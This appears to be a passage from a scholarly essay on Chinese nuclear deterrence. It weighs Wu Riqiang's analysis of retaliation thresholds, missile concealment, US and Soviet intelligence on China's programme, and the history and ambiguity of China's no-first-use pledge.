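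Wu thinks both sides go too far. He criticizes Lieber and Press for assuming that the United States has perfect intelligence about where China's weapons are. The chance of retaliation depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose the attacker aims three warheads at each of 20 missiles, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. If the attacker knows every location, it has a 99.2 percent chance of destroying each missile, and the chance of retaliation is about 9 percent. If it has only a 95 percent chance of knowing each missile's location, the chance of retaliation rises to about 51 percent.

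Even if extra warheads made the attacker certain to destroy every missile it had located, the chance of retaliation would still be 46 percent, because other missiles might remain hidden. Anything that improves the search, including AI that helps analysts go through satellite images, is therefore more dangerous to a hidden force than a larger enemy arsenal.

This criticism is most persuasive when the weaker state's missiles are mobile. But China's DF-5s stood in fixed silos, and Wu concedes that American satellites may have been able to find them despite their camouflage. In another paper, *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations* (2013), Wu calls Lieber and Press's conclusion "fatally flawed", but says large and highly effective missile defences would give the United States a real first-strike capability against China. In the formula, defences reduce the chance that a surviving missile arrives.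 If they stopped 90 percent of the warheads that would otherwise get through, the chance of retaliation in the first example would fall from 71 to 11 percent, the same effect as raising the chance of destroying each missile from 90 to 99 percent.

Wu disagrees with Goldstein, arguing that an attacker's doubt can be real but too small to deter. As proof, he points to 1969, when the Soviet Union threatened China even though China already had nuclear bombers and a few missiles. This seems right, and the formula leads to the same conclusion. If an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of four missiles, some uncertainty remains, but the risk of retaliation is only about 2 percent.

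### When leaders began to believe in Chinese retaliation

Wu looks for the time when leaders changed their minds about whether China could retaliate, and infers the threshold from the weapons China had by then. He does not try to express the threshold as a number.

He finds that in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when China depended on H-6 bombers and DF-2 missiles, neither foreign governments nor China's own leaders thought it could retaliate. Marshal Nie called the H-6 clumsy, slow and vulnerable, and thought the DF-2 would be useful for training and could at least "embolden ourselves". The missile force was also badly disordered during the Cultural Revolution. The Central Military Commission appointed Xiang Shouzhi as its commander in July 1967, but his opponents denounced him 43 days later, before he had taken up the post or heard of his appointment.

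Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told a National Security Council meeting in August 1971 that the United States had no disarming capability against the Soviet Union, "but we do have some against China". Wu's shorter paper also quotes him as saying that the United States could use such a capability "to regulate their actions in local situations". Lieber and Press made a very similar argument 35 years later. Yet six months after the meeting, Nixon was in Beijing improving relations. Kissinger claimed only "some" capability, so he may have doubted that a strike would fully succeed, but fear of Chinese retaliation is a poor explanation for American restraint in 1971.

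American assessments changed after China deployed the DF-3. In a 1974 estimate, US intelligence analysts concluded that China had "a modest but credible nuclear retaliatory capability against the USSR", and that concealment, mobility and hardening (putting weapons in strong shelters) had made its force somewhat more likely to survive an attack. Wu dates the Soviet change of mind to about the same time, citing Colonel Viktor Stefashin, a specialist on China's nuclear forces, who wrote in 1994 that China had created substantial nuclear forces only in 1974.

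China had about 25 DF-3s at that point. Each needed many service trucks and at least four hours of preparation before launch. Wu concludes that a state with hidden, mobile missiles that can reach an opponent's homeland or overseas bases can convince that opponent it is able to retaliate. He calls this threshold surprisingly low, though still demanding for a country that has only just acquired the bomb.

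China's own leaders took about ten years longer to be convinced. Zhou Enlai had warned that the missile force might become an "empty shell", and until the Cultural Revolution ended it could not launch missiles without help from the defence industry or the test bases. Its troops first managed a launch on their own in March 1977, in an exercise with only one regiment and an old type of missile. Every year, after its experienced soldiers left, the force could not operate its missiles for six months. It solved this in about 1980 by training recruits separately.

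When the missile force went on combat duty in 1984, it had about 110 DF-3s, eight DF-4s and two DF-5s. In December 1986 Zhang Aiping said that China had few nuclear weapons and that they were of poor quality, but that China could strike back.

For about a decade, foreign governments credited China with an ability that its own leaders did not think it had. Wu explains that intelligence agencies can see a deployed missile much more easily than they can find out whether its crew is able to fire it, so they assume the worst. He thinks this made both sides more cautious, because each overestimated what the other could do. That is plausible, but it also means that China was protected partly by other governments' mistaken beliefs about its forces. If Soviet intelligence had learned how few regiments could launch without help, the deterrent would have been weaker, even with the same number of missiles.

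The evidence for the threshold is thinner than the precise dates suggest. The 1974 estimate was an American opinion about what China could do to the Soviet Union, so it is little evidence of what Washington feared China could do to the United States. The Soviet date rests on one article published twenty years later. Wu had no foreign assessments from after the mid-1970s and assumed that foreign governments went on believing in Chinese retaliation. The American scholar Gregory Treverton gave that assumption some support in 1980, when he wrote that Moscow had to expect some Chinese missiles to survive any Soviet first strike.

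Leaders may believe that a country can retaliate but hold back from attacking it for other reasons. Wu describes no crisis after 1974 in which an opponent considered a strike and gave up the idea because of the DF-3. About 25 hidden missiles seem to have convinced American analysts that China could retaliate, but it is unknown whether they would have stopped a government that badly wanted to attack.

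### How far China was from assured retaliation

Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, used a simplified nuclear exchange model to estimate how much of China's force would be left to retaliate after a Soviet attack in 1984 and after a US attack in 2000 or 2010. He found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" in all three years. Yet by his account, China's leaders became confident in 1984 that they could strike back.

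China relied on different weapons in the three cases. In 1984 nearly all of its 120 or so missiles were DF-3s, which could reach much of the Soviet Union. In 2000 its silo-based DF-5s were the only Chinese missiles that could reach the continental United States. By 2010 China also had the DF-31A, a solid-fuelled, road-mobile missile that the American defence department considered operational from 2007.

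The formula given earlier is much cruder than an exchange model, but it shows that even 120 missiles might not have ensured a retaliatory hit. If a Soviet attack had destroyed each missile with 99 percent probability and 60 percent of the survivors had reached their targets, the chance of at least one hit would have been about 51 percent. With a 90 percent probability of destroying each missile, the chance would have been over 99 percent. The chance of a hit therefore depended heavily on how well a surprise attack would have worked against missiles that sat unfuelled in caves, with most of their warheads stored elsewhere.

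"Assured" is a demanding standard. In his 2013 article Wu defines it as being able to retaliate after the worst case, a surprise attack that comes without any warning while the force is at its normal level of alert. He lists four ways to meet it:

- a very large arsenal
- quiet submarines, with at least one always on patrol
- missiles in silos that are ready to launch as soon as sensors detect an attack
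- mobile missiles that keep moving at random

China had none of these. But most wars follow a crisis, and with a few days' warning China could have dispersed its missiles and fitted their warheads. A force that fails the worst-case test could still have a good chance of retaliating in a more likely kind of war.

Wu concludes that China's criterion for effective deterrence is very low. The abstract of a talk he gave at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2019), an American nuclear weapons laboratory, attributes this to China's faith in the nuclear taboo, the widespread feeling that using nuclear weapons is unacceptable, and adds that Chinese leaders put political control of the weapons ahead of the weapons' ability to survive an attack. China's leaders, on this account, thought an attacker's uncertainty allowed them to have fewer weapons, while American planners treat uncertainty as a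 reason to have more, in case some fail.

This inference from behaviour to belief is open to the same objection as Lewis's, since a force can be vulnerable for reasons its owner did not choose. It is fairly convincing for 2000 and 2010, when China could have kept some missiles on alert with warheads attached but did not. It is less convincing for 1984, when the missile force had only recently learned to launch without outside help and may not have been able to stay on alert.

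The leaders' own standard is also uncertain. Marshal Nie said that China's weapons were meant to give it "the rudimentary means of counter strike", and Wu takes "rudimentary" to mean that retaliation had to be possible but not certain. According to Blair (2005), Mao had a stricter requirement, a handful of bombs that could be "reliably delivered" against the United States or the Soviet Union. China could claim to meet Nie's standard within a few years of its first test, but it did not meet the standard Blair describes while Mao was alive. If the exchange model is right, it still had not met that standard in 2010.

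## Concealment in place of numbers

A state that wants more of its missiles to survive an attack can build more of them or make each one harder to find. China relied mainly on concealment. Wu quotes Deng Xiaoping describing this in August 1978 as "the use of modern weapons for fighting guerrilla war". Like guerrillas, the missile crews would stay out of sight of a stronger enemy and strike back later.

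Some American analysts had expected this. In *The Communist Chinese Threat*, a study for the Pentagon that came out before China's first nuclear test, Keesing (1963) predicted that China would believe it had to hide its missiles, because its force would be inferior and its opponents could photograph its territory from above. He expected great secrecy, mobile missiles and storage sites dug into mountains. He also thought a force hidden this way would not necessarily need to launch quickly.

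### How China hid its missiles

To disarm China, an attacker had to find each missile, recognise it as a missile and destroy it. Storing missiles in caves made all of this harder. A satellite could photograph the entrance but could not count what was inside, and the rock gave some protection from blast. Wu adds that a missile can stand on the far side of a mountain, or between two mountains, where the terrain blocks a direct hit. A cave's weak point is its entrance, because an attacker who finds the entrance can bury it and trap the missile without destroying the missile itself.

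China later built a tunnel network, which the press nicknamed the "underground Great Wall". It offers similar protection, because even an attacker who has mapped every entrance doesn't know which tunnels hold missiles.

Wu uses Chinese press reports to piece together the army's plans for its mobile missiles. If the army saw signs that an enemy was preparing a nuclear attack, it would move the missiles from underground stores to hidden sites, and then to launch sites when the order came. Otherwise the missiles would stay underground during the attack, and the crews would roll out and fire whatever survived. Moving the missiles would protect them from a strike on known bases, but only if the warning came in time and the leaders acted on it. An enemy might also mistake the movement for preparations to attack. Keeping the missiles underground would require no warning but would leave them in places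 the enemy might already have found.

Moving a missile also made it easier to see. Even the DF-21, a solid-fuelled missile that China first tested successfully in 1985, travelled with vehicles for fire control, power, aiming and inspection. The older DF-3 needed still more trucks to carry its fuel. According to a 2006 report in the army's newspaper, crews stopped and camouflaged their vehicles when warned of a satellite overhead. Each stop delayed their arrival at the launch site.

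Chinese news reports have claimed that camouflage could make missiles invisible to the naked eye and to China's own reconnaissance aircraft and satellites. These reports are weak evidence that the camouflage would have fooled the United States, whose satellites were probably better.

China also used decoys to make its real weapons harder to identify. Fravel and Medeiros report that the missile force's early ideas about survival amounted to little more than decoys and ambiguity about its bases and size. Decoys are most useful against an enemy with few warheads. If China had hidden 20 missiles among 180 convincing fakes, an attacker with 1,000 warheads could still have aimed five at each of the 200 sites.

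The longer a missile's range, the more territory an attacker may have to search for it. Keesing calculated that a missile with a range of 700 nautical miles, about 1,300 kilometres, could reach nearly every important target around China's borders. He preferred 1,100 nautical miles, about 2,000 kilometres, partly because it would give China more choice about where to put its missiles. The DF-2's range was below the lower figure. It had to be in north-eastern China to hit American bases in Japan, and it depended on fixed support facilities that an attacker could look for. The DF-3 could reach the same bases from much deeper inside the country.

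Scattering the weapons across the countryside, far from the leaders in Beijing, would also have made them harder to control. China limited this danger by storing most warheads apart from the missiles and training crews to fit them at the launch sites, although this gave an attacker a way to disable missiles it had not found.

Concealment only partly replaced numbers. In the army's 1987 textbook on strategy, Chinese officers called for more missile bases and more mobility so that an enemy could not work out where launches would come from. They also wanted a moderate increase in the number of missiles.

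### What an opponent has to know

A hidden weapon can't deter an attacker who doesn't suspect it exists, even though it can still be used to retaliate. In the earlier example, one undiscovered missile raised the chance of retaliation from 11 to about 65 percent, but an attacker unaware of the missile would still estimate the risk at 11 percent. To deter an attack, a state has to let its opponents know that it has nuclear weapons while hiding where they are.

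China announced its first nuclear test at once, but it did not show its nuclear missiles in public until the National Day parade of 1984, which included the DF-3, DF-4, DF-5 and the submarine missile JL-1. Television commentators described the types of missile without naming them. The DF-3 had by then been in service for about thirteen years, so China had largely left foreign intelligence agencies to discover for themselves that it had a deterrent.

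Hiding the missiles' locations helps deterrence most. It makes them harder to destroy without necessarily suggesting that there are many. Hiding their number can help or hurt. Suppose an attacker has found 18 missiles. If it knows that China has 20, it knows that two are still hidden and has good reason to hold back. If it knows that China has exactly 18, it can be much more confident of destroying them all. If it doesn't know the total, it can't tell whether it has found them all, which is the doubt China wanted to create. But an overconfident government might assume there are only 18 and attack. Secrecy about numbers therefore protects a state only if its opponents suspect that they have missed some of its weapons.

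Keesing predicted that China would exaggerate its missile force, which would have encouraged opponents to overestimate it. Chinese leaders instead told foreign visitors that they had only a few weapons and refused to give a figure.

Other nuclear powers could be more open than China because they had quiet submarines or large arsenals, and China had neither. Wu explains in his chapter of Li and Zhao that Britain and France can publish how many missiles they have because each keeps a quiet submarine hidden at sea. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually exchanged the coordinates of their missile bases under arms control treaties, since each had too many weapons for the other to destroy.

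Wu thinks China would weaken its deterrent by disclosing the exact number of its weapons, where it keeps them, or the precise range, accuracy and guidance of its missiles. He sees no harm, and perhaps some benefit, in giving a rough upper limit, naming new missiles and announcing flight tests. This seems broadly right, although an upper limit does more to reassure opponents than to deter them, because the real number could be far lower. Flight tests are better for deterrence because they are evidence that the missiles work.

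Li Bin expects secrecy about numbers to matter less as China's missiles become better at surviving an attack. The missiles will then depend on what he calls geographical ambiguity, meaning doubt about where they are. Knowing how many missiles there are is of little use to an opponent that can't find them.

### What American intelligence found and missed

In the early 1960s the United States watched China's nuclear programme with satellites and U-2 spy planes flown by pilots from Taiwan. Declassified estimates published by the National Security Archive (2001), a research group in Washington, and in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) show that American analysts could find a large installation and still misjudge its purpose.

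In April 1962 the CIA knew about a plant at Lanzhou, in north-western China, but did not realise it was a gaseous diffusion plant, built to enrich uranium for bombs. The next year, U-2 photographs revealed a reactor at Baotou, in northern China, which analysts thought could make enough plutonium for a few weapons a year. They concluded that China's first bomb would use plutonium. By July 1963 they understood what China was building at Lanzhou but thought the plant would be too small to supply even one test.

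China's first bomb, tested in October 1964, used uranium, "to our surprise", as Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded. The uranium came from Lanzhou, but weeks after the test State Department analysts still could not explain its source. They thought Lanzhou had not been running long enough, knew of no other Chinese source and found it hard to believe that the Soviet Union had supplied it. Anyone planning an attack from these estimates might have concentrated on Baotou and treated Lanzhou as less urgent.

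American analysts also disagreed about when China would test. In February 1961 Air Force officers suggested that a test might come later that year, almost three years too early. In August 1964 the CIA thought China would not test until after the end of the year, even though it knew about a 325-foot test tower at Lop Nur. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department whom Burr later interviewed, argued that China would not have built the tower unless a test was near. Whiting had also seen a report that Zhou Enlai, who wanted Mali's political support, had told its president to expect a test in October. Whiting persuaded the secretary of state to announce on 29 September that a test was coming, and China tested its bomb seventeen days later.

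These gaps in knowledge became part of the case against attacking. Robert Johnson of the State Department pointed out in 1964 that an attack might miss important facilities, that the United States could not be sure of eliminating China's nuclear capability, and that China could rebuild. He was concerned with factories and laboratories, because China had no nuclear missiles in service yet. His doubts are good evidence that incomplete intelligence discouraged an attack, but they don't show that hiding missiles would have the same effect.

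Bombers were fairly easy to count because they stood on airfields, and the American estimate of 1974 put the H-6 force at about 60 aircraft. We have less evidence about the missiles. The estimate's praise for China's concealment doesn't show how many missiles the analysts thought they had missed, or whether they could have located most of the DF-3s. Kissinger said in 1971 that the United States had "some" ability to disarm China, which suggests he thought it had located much of the force.

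### What the Soviet Union knew

Moscow knew a good deal about China's early weapons because it had supplied the designs. According to Wu, it gave China two R-2 missiles at the end of 1957. China copied the R-2 as the DF-1 and then developed the DF-2, which had twice the range. The Soviet Union also provided 300 Il-28 bombers and two larger Tu-16 bombers. China built the H-6 from the Tu-16s and the technical documents that came with them.

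Soviet engineers would therefore have understood the early missiles' weaknesses, including the need to fuel them shortly before launch and their reliance on radio guidance signals that an enemy could detect and jam. China stopped using radio guidance in the DF-2A, which it first flew successfully in November 1965.

Soviet specialists had also worked in China's nuclear programme and probably knew where many of its first facilities were. But they left in 1960, about six years before the DF-2A entered service. Their knowledge would have helped much more in attacking research centres and factories than in finding missiles in caves.

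Burr also describes a March 1963 CIA report about a statement by someone who was apparently a Soviet official. He expected China to have a plutonium weapon within a few years and claimed that Soviet aid had not included information on building a gaseous diffusion plant. If he was sincere and well informed, Moscow had made the same mistake as Washington about the first bomb. But the account is second-hand, and a Soviet official had reason to play down his government's help. There is no collection of Soviet estimates comparable to Burr's American documents for the years after China deployed missiles, so it remains uncertain how many launch sites Moscow could have found.

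### The dispute over transparency

Chinese scholars argue that openness favours the strong. The United States can publish the size of its arsenal at little risk, but each detail revealed about a small force may make it easier to destroy. Most of these scholars also think openness about intentions matters more than openness about capabilities. Western scholars usually reply that a government can change its intentions quickly or lie about them, whereas armed forces change slowly.

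China has been more open when it trusted the other side. In the 1980s and 1990s it let American visitors see almost all its nuclear weapons research facilities and its test sites, although it knew that some of the visitors were intelligence officers. The Americans learned a great deal about Chinese weapons this way, but visiting a laboratory doesn't reveal where the missiles are. The visits ended after a congressional report in 1999 accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

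The main objection to secrecy is that it leads opponents to assume the worst. Phillip Karber, a professor at Georgetown University, and the Russian general Viktor Yesin have argued that China has thousands of nuclear weapons. The title of a 2011 *Wall Street Journal* article on the tunnels was a question about how many "nukes" China had.

Wu replies that China lacks the material for thousands of warheads. Like Lewis, he calculates how many warheads China's material could make, but he counts highly enriched uranium as well as plutonium, and finds enough for 450 to 640. He assumes that China holds about half of the material in reserve, which leaves enough for 200 to 300. This is a strong argument against claims of thousands, but it depends on outsiders' estimates of how much material China has produced.

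Overestimates can endanger the state that keeps the secret. Shortly before China's first test, a Pentagon office assumed that Chinese nuclear forces would grow rapidly and warned that by 1980 a serious conflict with China could threaten 100 million American lives. In 1980, China still had no deployed missile that could reach Washington. Burr thinks the forecast was typical of officials who believed the United States would have to attack China's nuclear facilities. So although hiding where weapons are makes a preventive attack harder to carry out, secrecy about how many a state plans to build can strengthen the case for one.

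There is less reason to blame Chinese secrecy for the arms race. The American stockpile shrank by about a third between 1964 and 1991 while China's grew, and the United States and the Soviet Union built their forces mainly against each other. Wu concedes, though, that exaggerated ideas of China's arsenal have led some foreign scholars to oppose further cuts in their own countries' weapons.

He also criticizes how much China classifies. The address of the missile force's headquarters was still secret after several senior American officials had visited it. The lack of public information also makes it hard for Chinese citizens to debate nuclear policy. Yang Chengjun, another Chinese analyst, sees excessive secrecy as a sign of weak confidence.

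In his chapter of Li and Zhao, Wu recommends that China publish an upper limit of 300 or 500 warheads, name all its nuclear weapons and announce most of its strategic missile tests. An upper limit would counter claims that China has thousands of warheads without revealing their locations. But it would work only if other governments believed it, and inspectors thorough enough to confirm the number might also learn where the weapons were.

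## What the no-first-use pledge did

On the day of its first nuclear test, China pledged *no first use*, meaning it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict. The pledge was easy to make, and China's opponents could not verify it. It could still have protected China if it made them less afraid of a surprise attack, and the way China kept its weapons gave them some reason to believe the pledge.

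### What China promised

The pledge is a single sentence in the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued on 16 October. In it China promised not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". The pledge made no exception for an invasion or for a war China was losing. In a letter written the next day and reported by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Zhou Enlai repeated that China would never use nuclear weapons first, and added that it would use them "only in legitimate self-defence". This second wording is looser, because a country resisting a conventional invasion is also defending itself.

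In 1964 China also proposed a summit of all countries, at which existing and future nuclear powers would undertake not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear countries, nuclear-free zones or each other. China made that promise to non-nuclear countries only later, on its own and without conditions. Writers often date the promise to 1964. *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015), for example, lists it among the policies China announced with its nuclear test that year.

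The difference mattered because the only American targets China's first missiles could reach were bases in Asian countries, such as Japan, that had no nuclear weapons of their own. Taken literally, an unconditional promise not to use nuclear weapons against such countries would have ruled out even retaliation against those bases.

The 1964 pledge covered the use of nuclear weapons but not threats to use them. China did not explain what it would do if an enemy bombed its missiles with conventional explosives, or if enemy missiles were still in the air. It accepted no inspections and no limit on how many weapons it could build or how quickly it could fire them. China could withdraw the pledge at any time, because the pledge was a declaration and not a treaty.

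The statement contains no military argument for the pledge. A Chinese document of 3 November 1964, published by the Wilson Center, gives a political reason. It says China wanted to break the big powers' nuclear monopoly and eliminate nuclear weapons, and had made the pledge "for this very reason".

### How a promise could prevent an attack

The military argument concerns crises, in which each government may attack because it thinks the other is about to. The American strategist Thomas Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". If China's opponents believed its pledge, they would have one less reason to strike first. Cunningham and Fravel argue that strict no first use makes crises safer because a nuclear war could then begin only if the United States started it.

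Suppose a stronger power thinks a surprise Chinese attack would destroy five of its cities. If it attacks first, it expects a 20 percent chance of losing one city, an average loss of 0.2 cities. If it waits and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that China is about to attack, its average loss is 0.5 cities, so attacking looks safer. If it believes the pledge enough to lower that chance to 1 percent, the average loss from waiting falls to 0.05 cities, and it has good reason to hold back. The average losses from attacking and waiting are equal when it puts the chance of a Chinese attack at 4 percent.

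The more vulnerable a country's nuclear force is, the more it needs to reassure its rivals that it won't strike first. If the stronger power saw only a 2 percent chance of retaliation, attacking would look safer than waiting once it put the chance of a Chinese attack above 0.4 percent.

The calculation applies only to an attacker who fears an imminent Chinese strike. A government planning a preventive attack worries about what China might do in ten years, so a promise about the present does little to change its mind. The American case in 1964 for attacking China's nuclear plants was mostly preventive.

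China also gave up very little by making the pledge. It could not disarm either superpower, so using nuclear weapons first would have invited its own destruction. Major General Yao Yunzhu, whom Cunningham and Fravel quote, similarly thought that in a war over Taiwan it would be "useless" for China to try to deter American conventional intervention with nuclear weapons, because the United States could dominate any escalation.

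### What the pledge could not do

China's opponents could not verify that its leaders would keep the no-first-use pledge if they were losing a war. Even if Mao meant it, he or a successor could change his mind before an opponent could find out.

The pledge also gave China no protection against a conventional invasion. The United States and its NATO allies refused to make the same promise because they wanted the threat of nuclear first use to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. China faced Soviet armies on its own border but renounced that threat. It relied instead on *people's war*, the doctrine of exhausting an invader in a long conventional and guerrilla war fought by a mobilised population. The 1964 statement reflects this doctrine in its claim that people, not weapons, decide wars.

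Soviet commanders could not have been sure that China would keep its pledge while its armies were collapsing, so China's nuclear weapons may still have discouraged an invasion. But they would have done so only to the extent that Moscow doubted the pledge. China could not fully reassure the Soviet Union about a surprise attack while keeping it uncertain about how China would respond to an invasion.

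The most serious objection is that China promised not to use nuclear weapons first even though its force might not survive a nuclear attack. In the earlier example of 20 missiles, 60 percent of those launched reach their targets. An average of 12 warheads would arrive if China fired first, but only about one if it waited for an attack that destroyed nine missiles in ten. General John Cary of the US Air Force warned in a 1962 study, which Burr reproduces, that the vulnerability of China's nuclear forces "may invite US counterforce operations".

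### How China kept its weapons

China's opponents could watch how it handled its missiles, even though they could not inspect its intentions. China kept the missiles unfuelled and their warheads in distant depots, so it could not launch them at a few minutes' notice. To attack by surprise, it would have had to move the warheads across the country, fit them and fuel the missiles, and its opponents would have had some chance of noticing.

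China's nuclear plans were also consistent with the pledge. Cunningham and Fravel found only one kind of nuclear operation in the army's textbooks from 1987 to 2013, a "nuclear counterstrike campaign" to be carried out after a nuclear attack on China. China had no doctrine for using nuclear weapons on the battlefield. A state with such a doctrine has to keep small nuclear weapons near the front, where commanders may want to fire them before the enemy overruns their positions. Because China did not plan for battlefield use, it avoided one of the most likely ways of breaking its pledge.

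This restraint is weaker evidence of China's intentions in the 1960s and 1970s than in later decades, because China could not have kept its early missiles ready to fire even if its leaders had wanted to. But an opponent worried about a surprise attack may have cared more about what China was able to do than about whether its limits were deliberate.

The central warhead depot and slow fuelling made the pledge believable, but an attacker could exploit both, and Cunningham and Fravel add that the fuel stores were vulnerable too. The lack of battlefield weapons was also a weakness, because short-range weapons spread among many army units would have given an attacker more targets to find.

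In a crisis, China would have had to choose between looking peaceful and protecting its weapons, because dispersing its missiles and fitting their warheads would also have been steps towards a first strike. A 2004 textbook for the missile force describes three levels of alert. At the lowest, Level 3, only the main command post is staffed. At Level 2, teams prepare to enter a reserve post and a rear post, and at Level 1 all three are staffed and ready to receive orders. Staffing the extra posts helps the force survive, but an opponent who detected the change would have to guess whether China was protecting its weapons or preparing to strike first.

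Chinese strategists know about this problem. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* admits that preparing for nuclear combat could "push the nuclear adversary to escalate the conflict". China had already faced the problem when it put its forces on alert in October 1969.

One way to protect a vulnerable force is *launch on warning*, which means firing when sensors detect incoming missiles, before they land. The 2013 textbook says this is compatible with no first use, because the enemy would already have launched its missiles. Some of the Chinese experts Cunningham and Fravel interviewed disagreed. One pointed out that China would not know whether an incoming missile was nuclear until it landed. If the missile turned out to be conventional, or the warning was false, China would have used nuclear weapons first. Launch on warning might also require the Central Military Commission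 to authorize brigade commanders in advance to fire, which would weaken the political control that had made the force look safe.

### What American and Soviet officials thought

American officials were sceptical of Chinese promises long before the test. In 1960 the State Department dismissed Zhou's proposal for a peace pact and a nuclear-free zone in Asia and the western Pacific as "meaningless propaganda", according to the New Zealand Press Association's *U.S. Rejects Chinese Call For Pact*. On the day of the test, Johnson said in *Statement by the President on the First Chinese Nuclear Device* (1964) that its military significance "should not be overestimated". The pledge had evidently not removed concern about possible Chinese "nuclear blackmail", which Johnson spoke about in a broadcast soon afterwards, according to a press report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past.

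The best evidence of what officials thought in private comes from the minutes of a government committee on nuclear weapons, which Thompson (1964) sent to members in *Next Meeting of the Committee*. The minutes cover a meeting on 27 October, eleven days after the pledge, but do not mention the pledge. Richard Gardner of the State Department worried that China would use its bomb as a "counterdeterrent", neutralising American nuclear power in Asia or making people think it had. He told the meeting that possible Chinese first use was not "the real problem". China could use its bomb as a counterdeterrent without breaking its pledge, because the threat of retaliation alone might make the United States hesitate.

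Before the test, officials had worried about both kinds of danger. The U.S. State Department's *Highlights From Secretary of State Rusk's Policy Planning Meeting* records a discussion of how China might gain political leverage over India by threatening to drop one bomb on Calcutta. The officials also thought China might hope its nuclear weapons would deter others from responding to a major conventional attack. If they had trusted the pledge, it would have eased only the first worry.

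Many American analysts already expected China to be careful before it made the pledge. In documents published by Burr, analysts at RAND, a think tank working for the Air Force, predicted in 1962 that Chinese policy would probably remain "cautious and rational". In May 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau expected China to avoid "rash military action" because it was weak, feared nuclear retaliation and could not count on Soviet support. China's weakness had already given these analysts most of the reassurance that the pledge was meant to provide.

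The pledge may have done more for China's reputation elsewhere. The intelligence bureau had predicted that China would try to appear peaceful and benevolent to avoid losing support in Asia and Africa. According to Thompson, Secretary of State Dean Rusk was disappointed by how little other countries had condemned the test, and the committee discussed ways to encourage criticism. One participant remarked that the American government had itself softened the reaction. The pledge may also have softened it, but the minutes contain no evidence that it did.

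Evidence of Soviet opinion is scarce and mostly second-hand. The apparent Soviet official in the CIA report of March 1963 claimed that Chinese leaders thought nuclear war would destroy capitalism and leave Chinese survivors to "build a new world". He said Moscow had taken "extraordinary measures" to persuade them otherwise. A pledge alone would not have reassured anyone who believed this, but a Soviet official had reason to make China's leaders sound reckless during the two countries' quarrel.

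The October 1964 minutes also mention a report that Admiral Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, had just told the Indians that they should get nuclear weapons. If the report was true, at least one senior Soviet officer did not think India could rely on China's word. Thompson suspected that Moscow might lose interest in an uninspected ban on nuclear weapons now that China had them. None of this is a Soviet assessment of the pledge, and there is no good evidence that the pledge influenced Soviet decisions.

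### A conventional attack on nuclear forces

A conventional attack on China's nuclear weapons would make the pledge very hard to keep. If China responded with nuclear weapons, it would be the first to use them, but if it did nothing, it could lose its deterrent without any enemy using a nuclear weapon. A raid on its nuclear plants with conventional bombs would have posed the same problem in the 1960s, but China became more concerned as American conventional missiles grew faster and more accurate.

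Cunningham and Fravel studied Chinese military texts, including more than sixty articles from one army journal, and interviewed experts in Beijing in 2014. They concluded that China was allowing "limited ambiguity" about how the pledge applied, mainly to deter a conventional attack on its nuclear forces. In the mid-2000s Chinese strategists had openly debated whether to keep the pledge, partly because they feared conventional strikes on China's nuclear forces or on targets such as the Three Gorges Dam. China kept the pledge, but the debate left foreigners less sure that it was unconditional.

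The experts disagreed about whether China would respond to a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. Some thought it might if the attack had effects like those of a nuclear one, such as spreading radiation or destroying China's ability to retaliate. They were less sure about an attack on command posts, since some posts matter much more than others. Several said the government had already decided how to respond but would not make its decision public.

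Most of them doubted that the United States would attempt such an attack, or that it could find enough of the missiles. A few worried about smaller strikes. One suggested that the United States could destroy nuclear missiles, claim to have mistaken them for conventional ones, and then do it again. If each strike destroyed two of China's 20 missiles, China would have ten left after five strikes, but it might not think any single loss was worth a nuclear war. A clear Chinese threat to retaliate after the first loss would be hard to believe, and a clear promise not to retaliate would make the strikes safe for the attacker. China can avoid both problems by leaving its response unclear, but only if the attacker is cautious.

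The United States might also hit nuclear missiles by accident, because some Chinese missiles, such as the DF-21, have both nuclear and conventional versions. The political scientist Thomas Christensen has warned that American commanders would have strong reasons to attack China's conventional missiles in a war, and that Beijing might mistake this for an attack on its nuclear deterrent. Cunningham and Fravel found that China kept nuclear and conventional missiles in separate brigades and at separate locations, with one possible exception in Xinjiang. The brigades had separate chains of command but might share communications units and other support. Keeping the missiles apart makes an accident less likely, but outsiders cannot confirm the separation from public sources.

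The interviews are poor evidence of what China would do. The experts were anonymous, and none of them planned or operated China's nuclear missiles. Hints of a secret decision to retaliate also help to deter an attack whether or not the decision exists. According to the 2013 textbook, "allowing different people to speak with different voices" can sometimes deter better than a single message. The interviews are still good evidence that ambiguity exists and that Chinese experts see value in it.

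Cunningham and Fravel warn that the ambiguity also makes Americans more suspicious that China would abandon no first use altogether in a crisis, which could encourage them to plan the attack that China wants to prevent. In the earlier calculation, this suspicion would raise the stronger power's estimate of the chance that China strikes first and make waiting look more dangerous. Cunningham and Fravel think China accepted this risk to avoid building a larger arsenal, though China has since greatly expanded its arsenal.

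### The pledge today

China has kept the wording of 1964 almost unchanged. In 2013 it left the pledge out of a defence white paper, and some foreign analysts wondered whether its policy had changed. But the Federation of American Scientists' *New Chinese White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control* quotes the pledge, including the words "any time", from the 2019 edition. The fullest recent statement is in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office that commits the country to "no-first-use of nuclear weapons at any time and under any circumstances".

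The 2025 text promises more to countries without nuclear weapons than the 1964 statement did. China now "unconditionally undertakes not to use or threaten to use" nuclear weapons against them or against nuclear-free zones. The white paper leaves unclear whether a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces would release it from the pledge. The phrase "under any circumstances" suggests it would not, but China used the same phrase throughout the period in which Cunningham and Fravel found ambiguity.

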